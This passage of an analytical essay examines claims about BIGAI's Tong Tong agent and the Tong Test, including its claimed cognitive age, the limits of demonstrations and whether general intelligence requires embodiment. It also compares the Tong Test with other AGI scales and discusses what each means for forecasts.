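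A much simpler program could have given the same performance with only one rule, to fetch a towel whenever there is milk on a table. Xinhua reports that the behaviour came from an autonomous decision guided by values, not from a pre-set program, although Tong Tong's developers had programmed the preference for tidiness. These statements are compatible, because developers can give an agent a preference without writing out the steps that follow from it.

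The best evidence that Tong Tong was not following a simple rule is that the same preference apparently led it to deal with two different kinds of mess, the milk and the crooked frame. BIGAI could strengthen this evidence by publicly changing only that preference. If Tong Tong ignored the milk, shoes in the hallway and crumbs on the sofa when its preference for tidiness was low, a list of separate rules would be a much less plausible explanation.

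### How old is Tong Tong?

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | South China Morning Post | Behaviour and abilities like those of a three- or four-year-old |
| April 2024 | Yan | Mindset and values like those of a three- or four-year-old |
| May 2024 | Beijing Municipal Government | Behaves like a three- to four-year-old, after testing with TongTest |
| March 2025 | Yin and colleagues | Version 2.0 performs cognitive tasks like a five- to six-year-old |
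| 2025 | ICLR abstract | TongTest puts the agent at three to four |
| September 2025 | *Science* feature cited by BIGAI | Has "grown" from three to six |
| July 2026 | BIGAI brochure | Reached the intelligence of a five- to six-year-old, after many comparison tests |
| July 2026 | Xiaojing | Some abilities at five to six, by the team's own measure |

The cognitive age claimed for Tong Tong does not rise steadily. Zhu's abstract may have referred to the first version. But Yin and colleagues report that researchers expected Tong Tong to reach the full cognitive ability of a six-year-old by the end of 2025, and the brochure still put its cognitive age at five to six in July 2026, four months after the release of version 3.0.

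The last row compares only some of the agent's abilities to those of a five- or six-year-old, so the others could be well below or above that level. The March 2025 *Science* feature instead uses the age to describe how old the girl looks.

BIGAI also provides a way to translate ages into levels. Its chart lists L1 to L5 along with five bands, 0–6, 6–12, 12–24, 24–48 and 48–72, which appear to be ages in months. If the bands follow the order of the levels, L4 covers ages two to four and L5 covers four to six. The early claims would then place Tong Tong at L4 or the bottom of L5, and the later ones firmly at L5, the top of the scale. This reading would also put the levels at younger ages than their contents suggest. Intuitive psychology, at L3, would belong to the second year of life, although most children don't pass the puppet test of false beliefs until about four.

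L5 includes abstract thinking, social norms and ethics, but the three actions that reports describe in detail need roughly L3 abilities and value level 2. BIGAI may have chosen actions that are easy for an audience to follow, so this does not refute the age claim, but the evidence for L5 has to come from the tests.

BIGAI's public case does not include that evidence. The brochure mentions many comparison tests without identifying the tasks or giving scores for Tong Tong or the children. In January 2024 the institute said the Tong Test had nearly 100 specialised tasks and more than 50 general ones, so a full set of results would be very informative.

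The Beijing standard gives scores for children, but lists them alongside those of two unnamed multimodal models. Tong Tong is also missing from the two studies behind BIGAI's general rankings. The omission is strange because an agent designed to live in a simulated home should have an advantage over a chatbot there. A score well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 24.53 would be a striking result for BIGAI's approach.

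Even with published scores, an age estimate would need a margin of error. Suppose children aged four, five and six average 50, 58 and 66 on a test, and scores at each age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12. An agent that scores 60 is closest to the five-year-olds' average, but about one in five four-year-olds would do at least as well, and about three in ten six-year-olds would do worse.

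### What a demonstration leaves open

If Tong Tong really did choose to fetch the stool, the demonstration shows that BIGAI had an agent in early 2024 that could sometimes do this, which was a worthwhile achievement. A test also has to show how often the agent succeeds and in how wide a range of situations.

Developers choose the scene for a demonstration, and they naturally pick one that their agent handles well. The picture and the milk are also easy to notice, and the room may contain little else that needs attention. The Tong Test's generator is supposed to remove the developers' choice of scene by producing rooms they have not seen.

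An agent that usually fails will still produce a good recording if its developers let it try often enough. From the recording alone, viewers cannot tell it apart from an agent that succeeds every time. Live demonstrations are more convincing, but developers can rehearse them, and a success on stage still shows only one attempt.

Scripting is harder to detect because it comes in degrees. The developers might have written the whole sequence in advance, given the agent ready-made actions such as "wipe the table", or supplied only general knowledge and a preference. All three could look the same on a screen. Visitors to the January 2024 exhibition could interact with Tong Tong, so they had a chance to do something the developers had not expected. This would be a good check for scripting if visitors could hide the towel, but a weak one if they could only choose when to spill the milk.

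The most useful step would be to let outsiders run Tong Tong. BIGAI has published TongSIM's source code, so another laboratory could build its own rooms and keep them secret until the test. It would also need access to Tong Tong, a log of what the agent perceived and decided, and permission to publish the failures.

### Press and official reception

BIGAI cites two features in *Science* among the agent's achievements. On BIGAI's site, the Chinese text of the first ends with a note that the institute and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence supported the article. The English text on the same page has no such note. The note does not specify what the support was, but its wording suggests sponsored content rather than independent reporting by the journal's staff. The article's content is consistent with this, as it quotes Zhu at length and includes no outside researcher's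 assessment of Tong Tong.

The second feature, about Zhu's plans to simulate whole societies, has no such note in the version that Peking University's AI institute reproduces. It quotes only Zhu and a project collaborator. It is therefore unclear whether the feature was editorial or sponsored. Neither feature went through the review that *Science* gives research papers, and neither contains test scores.

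Readers can easily mistake the March 2025 article for the journal's own reporting. A blogger named Tony reposted it that way in *DeepSeek Creates Tong Tong*, as a report on an important step forward in general AI. His headline also credited the agent to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that the article mentions in its opening lines but that had nothing to do with Tong Tong.

The Zhongguancun Forum named Tong Tong one of its ten major achievements of 2024, and Beijing's government work report mentioned the agent in January 2025. These honours show how much importance the city attaches to the project, but they are not independent evidence of what the agent can do, because the city also funds the institute.

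### Less data and clearer explanations

BIGAI claims that Tong Tong is better than data-driven large models at learning efficiently, acting autonomously and explaining itself. The agent combines neural networks with probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic, in which a program works with explicit facts and rules. Zhu, BIGAI's director, compares language models to parrots, which can imitate many words. He wants to build agents that are more like crows, which pursue their own goals in the real world. In a July 2026 speech on the state of the industry, he argued that intelligence is by nature subjective and comes from inner values, not from passively fitting outside data.

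The argument about data is plausible in outline. An agent that values tidiness does not need separate examples for every kind of mess, because one value can generate many tasks. If it also learns with milk that cloth absorbs liquid, it can apply this to juice and rainwater. Zhu told Xiaojing that a person who sees a great many exam papers in advance, but never builds an organised understanding, does not gain general ability either.

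Whether Tong Tong learns from less data in practice depends partly on what counts as data. If programmers write thousands of facts and rules into the agent, it may need few examples, but only because they have supplied knowledge it would otherwise have to learn. Its neural networks may also have had a lot of training. A fair comparison would give Tong Tong and a language model the same unfamiliar task, such as using a new kind of door latch, count how many attempts each needed, and report what training and built-in knowledge each started with. The brochure gives no figures of this kind.

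BIGAI's own research also combines the two approaches. Its household agent, ValuePlanner, is driven by seven adjustable values but uses a language model, trained on an enormous amount of text, to propose goals. If this combination works well, it would support Zhu's view that agents need values but weaken his case that large models are the wrong foundation.

CSET cites openness to alternative methods as one reason BIGAI's project is credible. Xiaojing is more doubtful, noting that Tong Tong has yet to become a commercial success and asking whether Zhu's route is far-sighted or an unproven academic bet.

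The case for clearer explanations is stronger, because in a system with separate values and knowledge, a developer can look up how much weight tidiness had, which other goals the agent considered and why it expected the towel to work. Zhu sees this as a safety advantage. In a 2023 discussion with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, he argued that developers could keep agents within a limited range of abilities and values, as engineers first keep robots in cages, and widen the range once the agents had proved safe. BIGAI quotes him as saying that people can control agents better if they can represent the agents' architecture explicitly.

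The explanation is reliable only to the extent that the recorded values determine the behaviour. Developers can check this by changing a value's weight and seeing whether the agent behaves as they predicted. The explanation also doesn't cover what happens inside the neural networks. If Tong Tong mistook a white napkin for spilled milk, the values and the plan would explain why it fetched a towel but not why it made the mistake.

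## Whether general intelligence has to be shown in an embodied social world

Peng and colleagues built the Tong Test around a simulated home because they think an evaluator can judge general intelligence properly only in such a setting. Other researchers define AGI without reference to a body. A model that can prove theorems but cannot load a dishwasher may rank high under their definitions and low on the Tong Test.

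### The argument, premise by premise

The case for embodied testing that Peng and colleagues make has three premises:

1. General intelligence is the ability to behave well in an open-ended range of situations that nobody foresaw.
2. Human understanding and reasoning grow out of the interaction between an organism and its environment.
3. People develop AGI to serve human society, so it has to take part in daily life and industrial production.

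They conclude that evaluators should test AGI in an environment of dynamic embodied physical and social interactions (DEPSI).

Few researchers would dispute the first premise, but it also applies to agents without bodies. An agent that looks after a company's computers may face a situation nobody foresaw, such as two managers giving it contradictory orders during a power cut. The premise supports testing agents with surprises in both physical and software environments.

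There is good evidence for the second premise. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), several lines of research support the view that people's concepts are grounded in sensing and moving. But this premise is about how people acquire understanding, and an examiner can test a skill without repeating the way someone learned it. A child who learned to add with wooden blocks can show it on paper. Machines may also learn differently from people. The same paper concludes that the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent.

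The third premise concerns what AGI is for. An AI that designs a new medicine serves human society without entering anyone's home. Peng and colleagues also define embodiment loosely, allowing an agent to take the form of a human or an object in a physical or virtual environment. Their example is a teacher who appears in a virtual classroom and demonstrates with robot arms. Many chatbots could qualify if given an animated face, provided a figure on a screen is enough. Requiring the agent to handle objects would leave out many ways of being useful.

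Peng and colleagues also state a narrower conclusion, that only an AGI that passes tests in DEPSI can be expected to fit into people's daily lives, and together the premises make a good case for it. A written test is a poor substitute because models often fail to act on what they can correctly describe, as they did on the EnactToM benchmark.

To show that a system which fails in DEPSI lacks general intelligence, Peng and colleagues would also need the premise that fitting into human life is part of general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Mindplex that the test looked "fairly reasonable" but was clearly a test of "human-capable AGI", not of AGI in general. An AI might run a power grid, learn to run a railway and then work out how to manage a flood, yet have no idea how to comfort a baby. The Tong Test would hardly measure this ability to learn new kinds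 of work.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly argues that a concept of intelligence should ideally cover agents with very different bodies, or none. Peng and colleagues could reply that human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study, and that AGI will have to work among people. Those are sensible reasons to build a test of human-capable AGI, but they don't address Goertzel's point about the name.

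### The 2023 verdict on language models

Some of the reasons that Peng and colleagues gave in 2023 for not counting language models as AGI have aged much better than others.

The criticism that models are confined to language no longer applies to leading models, which take in images, operate software and control robots. The criticism that they are far from coping with the surprises of embodied life still holds in part, because household chores remain difficult for them.

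Another reason was that language models are essentially statistical systems that learn regularities from very large amounts of data. Even if this is accurate, it is a weak argument, because it only describes how engineers made the system. Evaluators can only determine whether such learning can produce general ability by looking at what the system does.

Peng and colleagues also mentioned that language models forget things. Researchers who do not think AGI needs a body later supported this criticism. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories and compared the result to amnesia.

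The strongest reason is that the models did not generate their own tasks from values. An agent asked to repair a program may now set itself dozens of smaller tasks, such as writing tests and reading the documentation, but it did not decide that the program was worth repairing. This may reflect how developers use models more than what the models can do. BIGAI's own ValuePlanner uses a language model to propose its goals. The NormAct results suggest that it is less certain whether a model would choose good goals.

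Finally, Peng and colleagues argued that without an embodied environment, it is hard to tell whether a language model is thinking or only writing fluently. A model might describe how to calm a baby by rearranging sentences from parenting books. Making the model act is a good check, but it can also be tested outside a home, by having it write programs or mathematical proofs. Fluent writing isn't enough to make a program run or a proof valid.

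### Zhu's criticism of large models

Song-Chun Zhu, BIGAI's director, has continued to defend the 2023 verdict. In a July 2026 speech, he criticised the idea that large models are AGI, or will be with a little more work, as a technical misjudgment that companies use to attract investment. He said the same of the scaling law, by which he meant the belief that AGI will emerge if developers keep adding data, parameters and computing power. He also dismissed warnings of human extinction as largely marketing by AI start-ups, but added that safety and regulation still matter.

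In an interview with Xiaojing the same month, Zhu gave three marks of a true AGI, all of which appear in the 2024 article: unlimited tasks, self-generated tasks and behaviour driven by values. Xiaojing also reports that Zhu's 2025 book likens large models to a brain in a vat, which can talk but whose words have no real connection to the world. Zhu considers social intelligence, which includes guessing people's intentions and reading between the lines, the last barrier to AGI. He says all current large models would score zero on a test of it.

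BIGAI's own results contradict this last claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at avoiding conflicts between guests in the seating test, though the test covers only a narrow part of social life.

Zhu also describes language models as pattern-matchers that lack real reasoning. That view has become much harder to defend, because in 2026 AI systems proved major theorems that had been open for decades. The systems could draw on earlier mathematics, but they had no written proofs to copy, so Zhu's comparison with a student who has seen the exam papers does not explain their success.

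Zhu's criticism of scaling is harder to assess. The strongest systems of 2026 owe their success to training in reasoning, software tools and teamwork between agents as well as to size, so they do not show that size alone is enough. Xiaojing reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still see plenty of room to improve large models. Leading Chinese companies are generally more cautious and treat large models as the most efficient technology available, but not as the end point. Xiaojing notes that both sides have interests at stake. The companies have invested heavily in large models, and Zhu leads an institute built on the alternative.

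### Does intelligence need a body?

Peng and colleagues call embodiment a promising path to AGI. In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues go further and hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their main evidence is that every agent people agree is intelligent has a body. They suggest that embodiment may be the difference between real general intelligence and simulated general intelligence, which language models may already show.

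Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reject this inference. All known intelligent agents are living organisms, but survival may simply be a goal hard enough to require intelligence. The same reasoning would also rule out intelligent computers, with or without bodies, because all known intelligent agents are made of living cells.

Their own argument starts from a definition. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They then ask what each of these requires:

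- Prediction requires only data, since language models learned to predict text without acting in the world.
- To be motivated, an agent has to treat some states as better than others, which means its symbols must refer to something outside themselves. Ma and Narayanan call this grounding.
- An agent learns about causes by acting and seeing what changes.
- Learning from experience requires both a way to tell good results from bad and a way to find actions that lead to better ones.

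An agent can meet all these requirements in a digital environment, provided the environment follows consistent rules. A program that edits a file, runs it and reads the error message is interacting with something real, although it has no location in space.

To illustrate this, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It sells small programs, compares the returns and puts more effort into what works. A human partner transfers money and passes websites' bot checks, but only on the model's instructions. The example is plausible, but the agent depends on someone with a body and a legal identity.

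Ma and Narayanan agree with Peng and colleagues that an agent has to interact with an environment to understand causes, but the two groups differ on whether that environment needs space and objects. They also differ on self-driven tasks, which Peng and colleagues require of any AGI. Ma and Narayanan regard creating new goals autonomously as a human trait, and say that an algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent.

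People with severe disabilities are a useful test of what a body contributes to intelligence. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) proposes a "Helen-Hawking model" of AGI, named after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed for much of his life. Such an AGI would have human-level cognition without human-level senses or dexterity, and could work with just a screen, keyboard and mouse.

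Stephen Hawking's case shows that poor motor skills do not rule out general intelligence. Neither his case nor Helen Keller's shows that a mind could develop without a body, because Hawking could move normally as a child and Keller learned language through touch. The Tong Test can accommodate such cases as long as BIGAI keeps the six grades separate.

### Three scales compared

Two well-known alternatives to the Tong Test do not require an AI to have a body. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents Google DeepMind's scale, which compares an AI with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" AGI reach the 90th and 99th percentiles.

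Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general but should not be a requirement for AGI. They do require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. They also accept that an AI might need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge. Embodiment would then be part of how a system reaches AGI, but not part of the definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their ten equally weighted domains on a leading psychological model of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces what this scheme omits. One version of the psychological model lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately dropped the six that are physical or sensory, to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and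 limbs. Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who compiled the list, is a co-author of their work.

| | What is rated | Is a body needed? | Do values count? | What the top level means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong Test | Five abilities and one set of values | Yes, real or simulated | Yes, on five levels | The most demanding tasks and concern for the group |
| DeepMind's levels | Performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks | No | Not graded | Better than every human (superintelligence) |
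| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten cognitive domains | No | Not graded | 100%, a match for a well-educated adult |

Level 5 therefore means superintelligence on DeepMind's scale, but on BIGAI's it may correspond to a child between four and six. An agent could reach the top of the Tong Test and still be far below DeepMind's "Competent" level, and a system that outperformed everyone at cognitive work could still get a low Tong Test grade for motor skills.

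*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score in which sensorimotor ability has half the weight and four kinds of reasoning share the other half. A system with perfect reasoning and no physical ability would score 0.5. It would score 0.8 if all five areas had equal weight, and 1 if physical ability did not count. No experiment can show which weight is correct, because the choice depends on what the designers mean by "general".

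Self-direction is also less settled in the other schemes than in the Tong Test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether performing well when prompted is enough. DeepMind's scale treats autonomy separately, as a choice people make about how to use a system. This is useful because a hospital may want a very capable AI that does nothing until a doctor asks.

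DeepMind has since moved somewhat closer to BIGAI's list of abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties, including social cognition. They place control of a body or robot under another faculty, the generation of outputs. They leave alignment with human values out of the taxonomy because they treat it as a "propensity", something a system tends to do, but they say evaluators need good tools to measure it. They add that tests of cognition cannot replace trials of the actual work a system will do. Testing a household robot in a simulated home would be a good example of such a trial.

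### Theorems and dishwashers

AI systems now produce mathematics that leading specialists could not, but the best models struggle with chores that most adults find easy, such as loading a dishwasher. Both sides of the debate over whether general intelligence needs a body can regard this as confirmation of their view.

On the first reading, proving the theorems is enough to show general intelligence. A system without a body proved them, which took planning, new ideas and the ability to recognise a dead end, and it used methods that carry over to programming and science. On this reading, loading a dishwasher mainly requires good hands and fast reactions, which are useful but have little to do with intelligence, since a person who breaks both arms can no longer load one but is just as intelligent as before.

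On the second reading, mathematics is unusually well suited to machines. The rules are exact, everything relevant can be written down, and a computer can check whether a proof is valid. In a kitchen, a plate may be hidden behind a pan, the instructions may not mention that the wooden spoon must be washed by hand, and nobody says whether the result is good enough. Computers beat the best chess players decades ago without being generally intelligent, and on this reading theorem proving is the same kind of achievement on a far larger scale.

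The choice of tasks can determine whether a model counts as an AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests of AGI, which Morris and colleagues discuss: understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, converting proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form, and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Only cooking needs a body. A model without one that passed the other four tests would narrowly fail, but it would count as an AGI if cooking were removed from the list.

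Critics can object that researchers dropped physical tasks from definitions of AGI because machines were bad at them. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer.

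Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI, the earliest known, covered almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. But according to Morris and colleagues, Shane Legg and Goertzel described AGI in terms of cognitive tasks when they began popularising the term in 2001. Some of the field's founders therefore chose early on to leave out the body, though later failures in robotics probably made that choice more attractive.

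Further theorems would not help to decide between the two readings, because both predict them. Two other kinds of evidence would be more useful.

One relevant piece of evidence is how easily language models learn to use a body. The LessWrong post *embodiment is indispensable for agi* states the strongest version of the view it opposes, that a model trained on text and images, with no data from robots, could operate any robot at least as well as a person using remote control. If models came close to this with little physical practice, they would have gained most of the necessary understanding without a body. General-purpose models have recently overtaken specialised systems on some robot benchmarks, which favours this view. But the general-purpose models still fail at many chores, and their developers do not publish all the training data.

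The other question is whether models fail because they lack dexterity or because they lack understanding. BIGAI could investigate this by running the newest models on its eight household chores, where ready-made commands handle walking and grasping. If the models did well, their trouble with the dishwasher would look like a problem of dexterity. If they still packed the wrong clothes and left the table half set, it would be much harder to say that they had general intelligence and only lacked a good robot.

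A third group of tasks, such as running a small online shop for a year, requires no body but involves vague goals, awkward customers and delayed results. If models could prove theorems but failed at running the shop, the difficulty would lie in open-ended situations rather than in the absence of a body. That result would support the first premise of Peng and colleagues but make their emphasis on embodiment look less important.

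Better names would resolve part of the disagreement. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "Physical AGI" for a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and learns what it lacks without being redesigned for each task. With this term, researchers could agree that a theorem-proving model is not a Physical AGI while still disagreeing about whether it is an AGI.

### What the scale means for forecasts

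A forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless the forecaster names the scale. The consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that "competent AGI" had arrived in 2026 with OpenAI's Astra model. But Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of DeepMind's paper placed AI at "Emerging", not yet "Competent". He also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years.

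Newer models explain some of the difference between these verdicts, but "competent" also means something different in each. Forrester uses it for the first of four stages, in which an AI is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. DeepMind's level requires an AI to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and neither definition requires physical tasks such as making tea.

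The Tong Test's requirements would generally push back the date at which AGI is achieved. An agent would need a body that works in unfamiliar homes, values that lead it to notice what needs doing, and conduct that fits the values of human society. Since an AGI has to meet every requirement, the date depends on whichever takes longest to meet. Even rapid progress in mathematics would not bring the date forward unless it also helped researchers meet the other requirements.

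An AI system could have large economic effects before all its abilities are advanced. Suppose an agent had Tong Test grades of L5 in vision, language, cognition and learning, L1 in motor skills and L2 in values. If BIGAI rated it by its lowest grade, it would be an L1 system overall. But if its L5 abilities matched those of skilled adults, it could still do much of the work that people now do at a computer. It would wait for instructions, but most employers would accept that and many would prefer it.

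Conversely, if L5 corresponds to a six-year-old, an agent could earn the Tong Test's top grade in all six dimensions inside a simulator and have almost no economic effect, because few businesses need a six-year-old's abilities in a simulation. Even a good physical version might be too slow or too expensive to replace a cleaner.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they reserve the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Morris and colleagues suggest that "Competent" AGI may bring rapid social change, and they associate widespread job losses with the "Expert" level. But they rate what a system could do, and law, cost or public opposition may delay its use for years.

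A body matters more for forecasts about particular industries. The LessWrong post lists manufacturing, construction, logistics, mining and farming as industries that an AI without a body could not serve adequately. This probably goes too far, since such an AI could still plan a building or schedule deliveries. But the physical work in these industries is a good reason to expect AI to change accounting sooner than bricklaying, and to forecast the two separately.

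Zhu accepts part of this. When Xiaojing asked whether a large model's path to AGI and its value to industry were two different matters, he said that of course they were. He added that few uses of large models had yet become stable businesses and that the industry was in a bubble. Those are claims about the economy, and they don't follow from his definition of AGI. Large models could transform office work within a few years even if he is right that they will never become AGI as he defines it.

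Policymakers who use such forecasts would do better to ask about specific abilities. For example, they could ask when an AI will complete 95% of unfamiliar chores in real homes, without instructions and for less than the cost of a cleaner. They could also ask when AI will do half the work that people are now paid to do at a computer. The answers could easily be a decade apart, and a single date for AGI would hide that difference.
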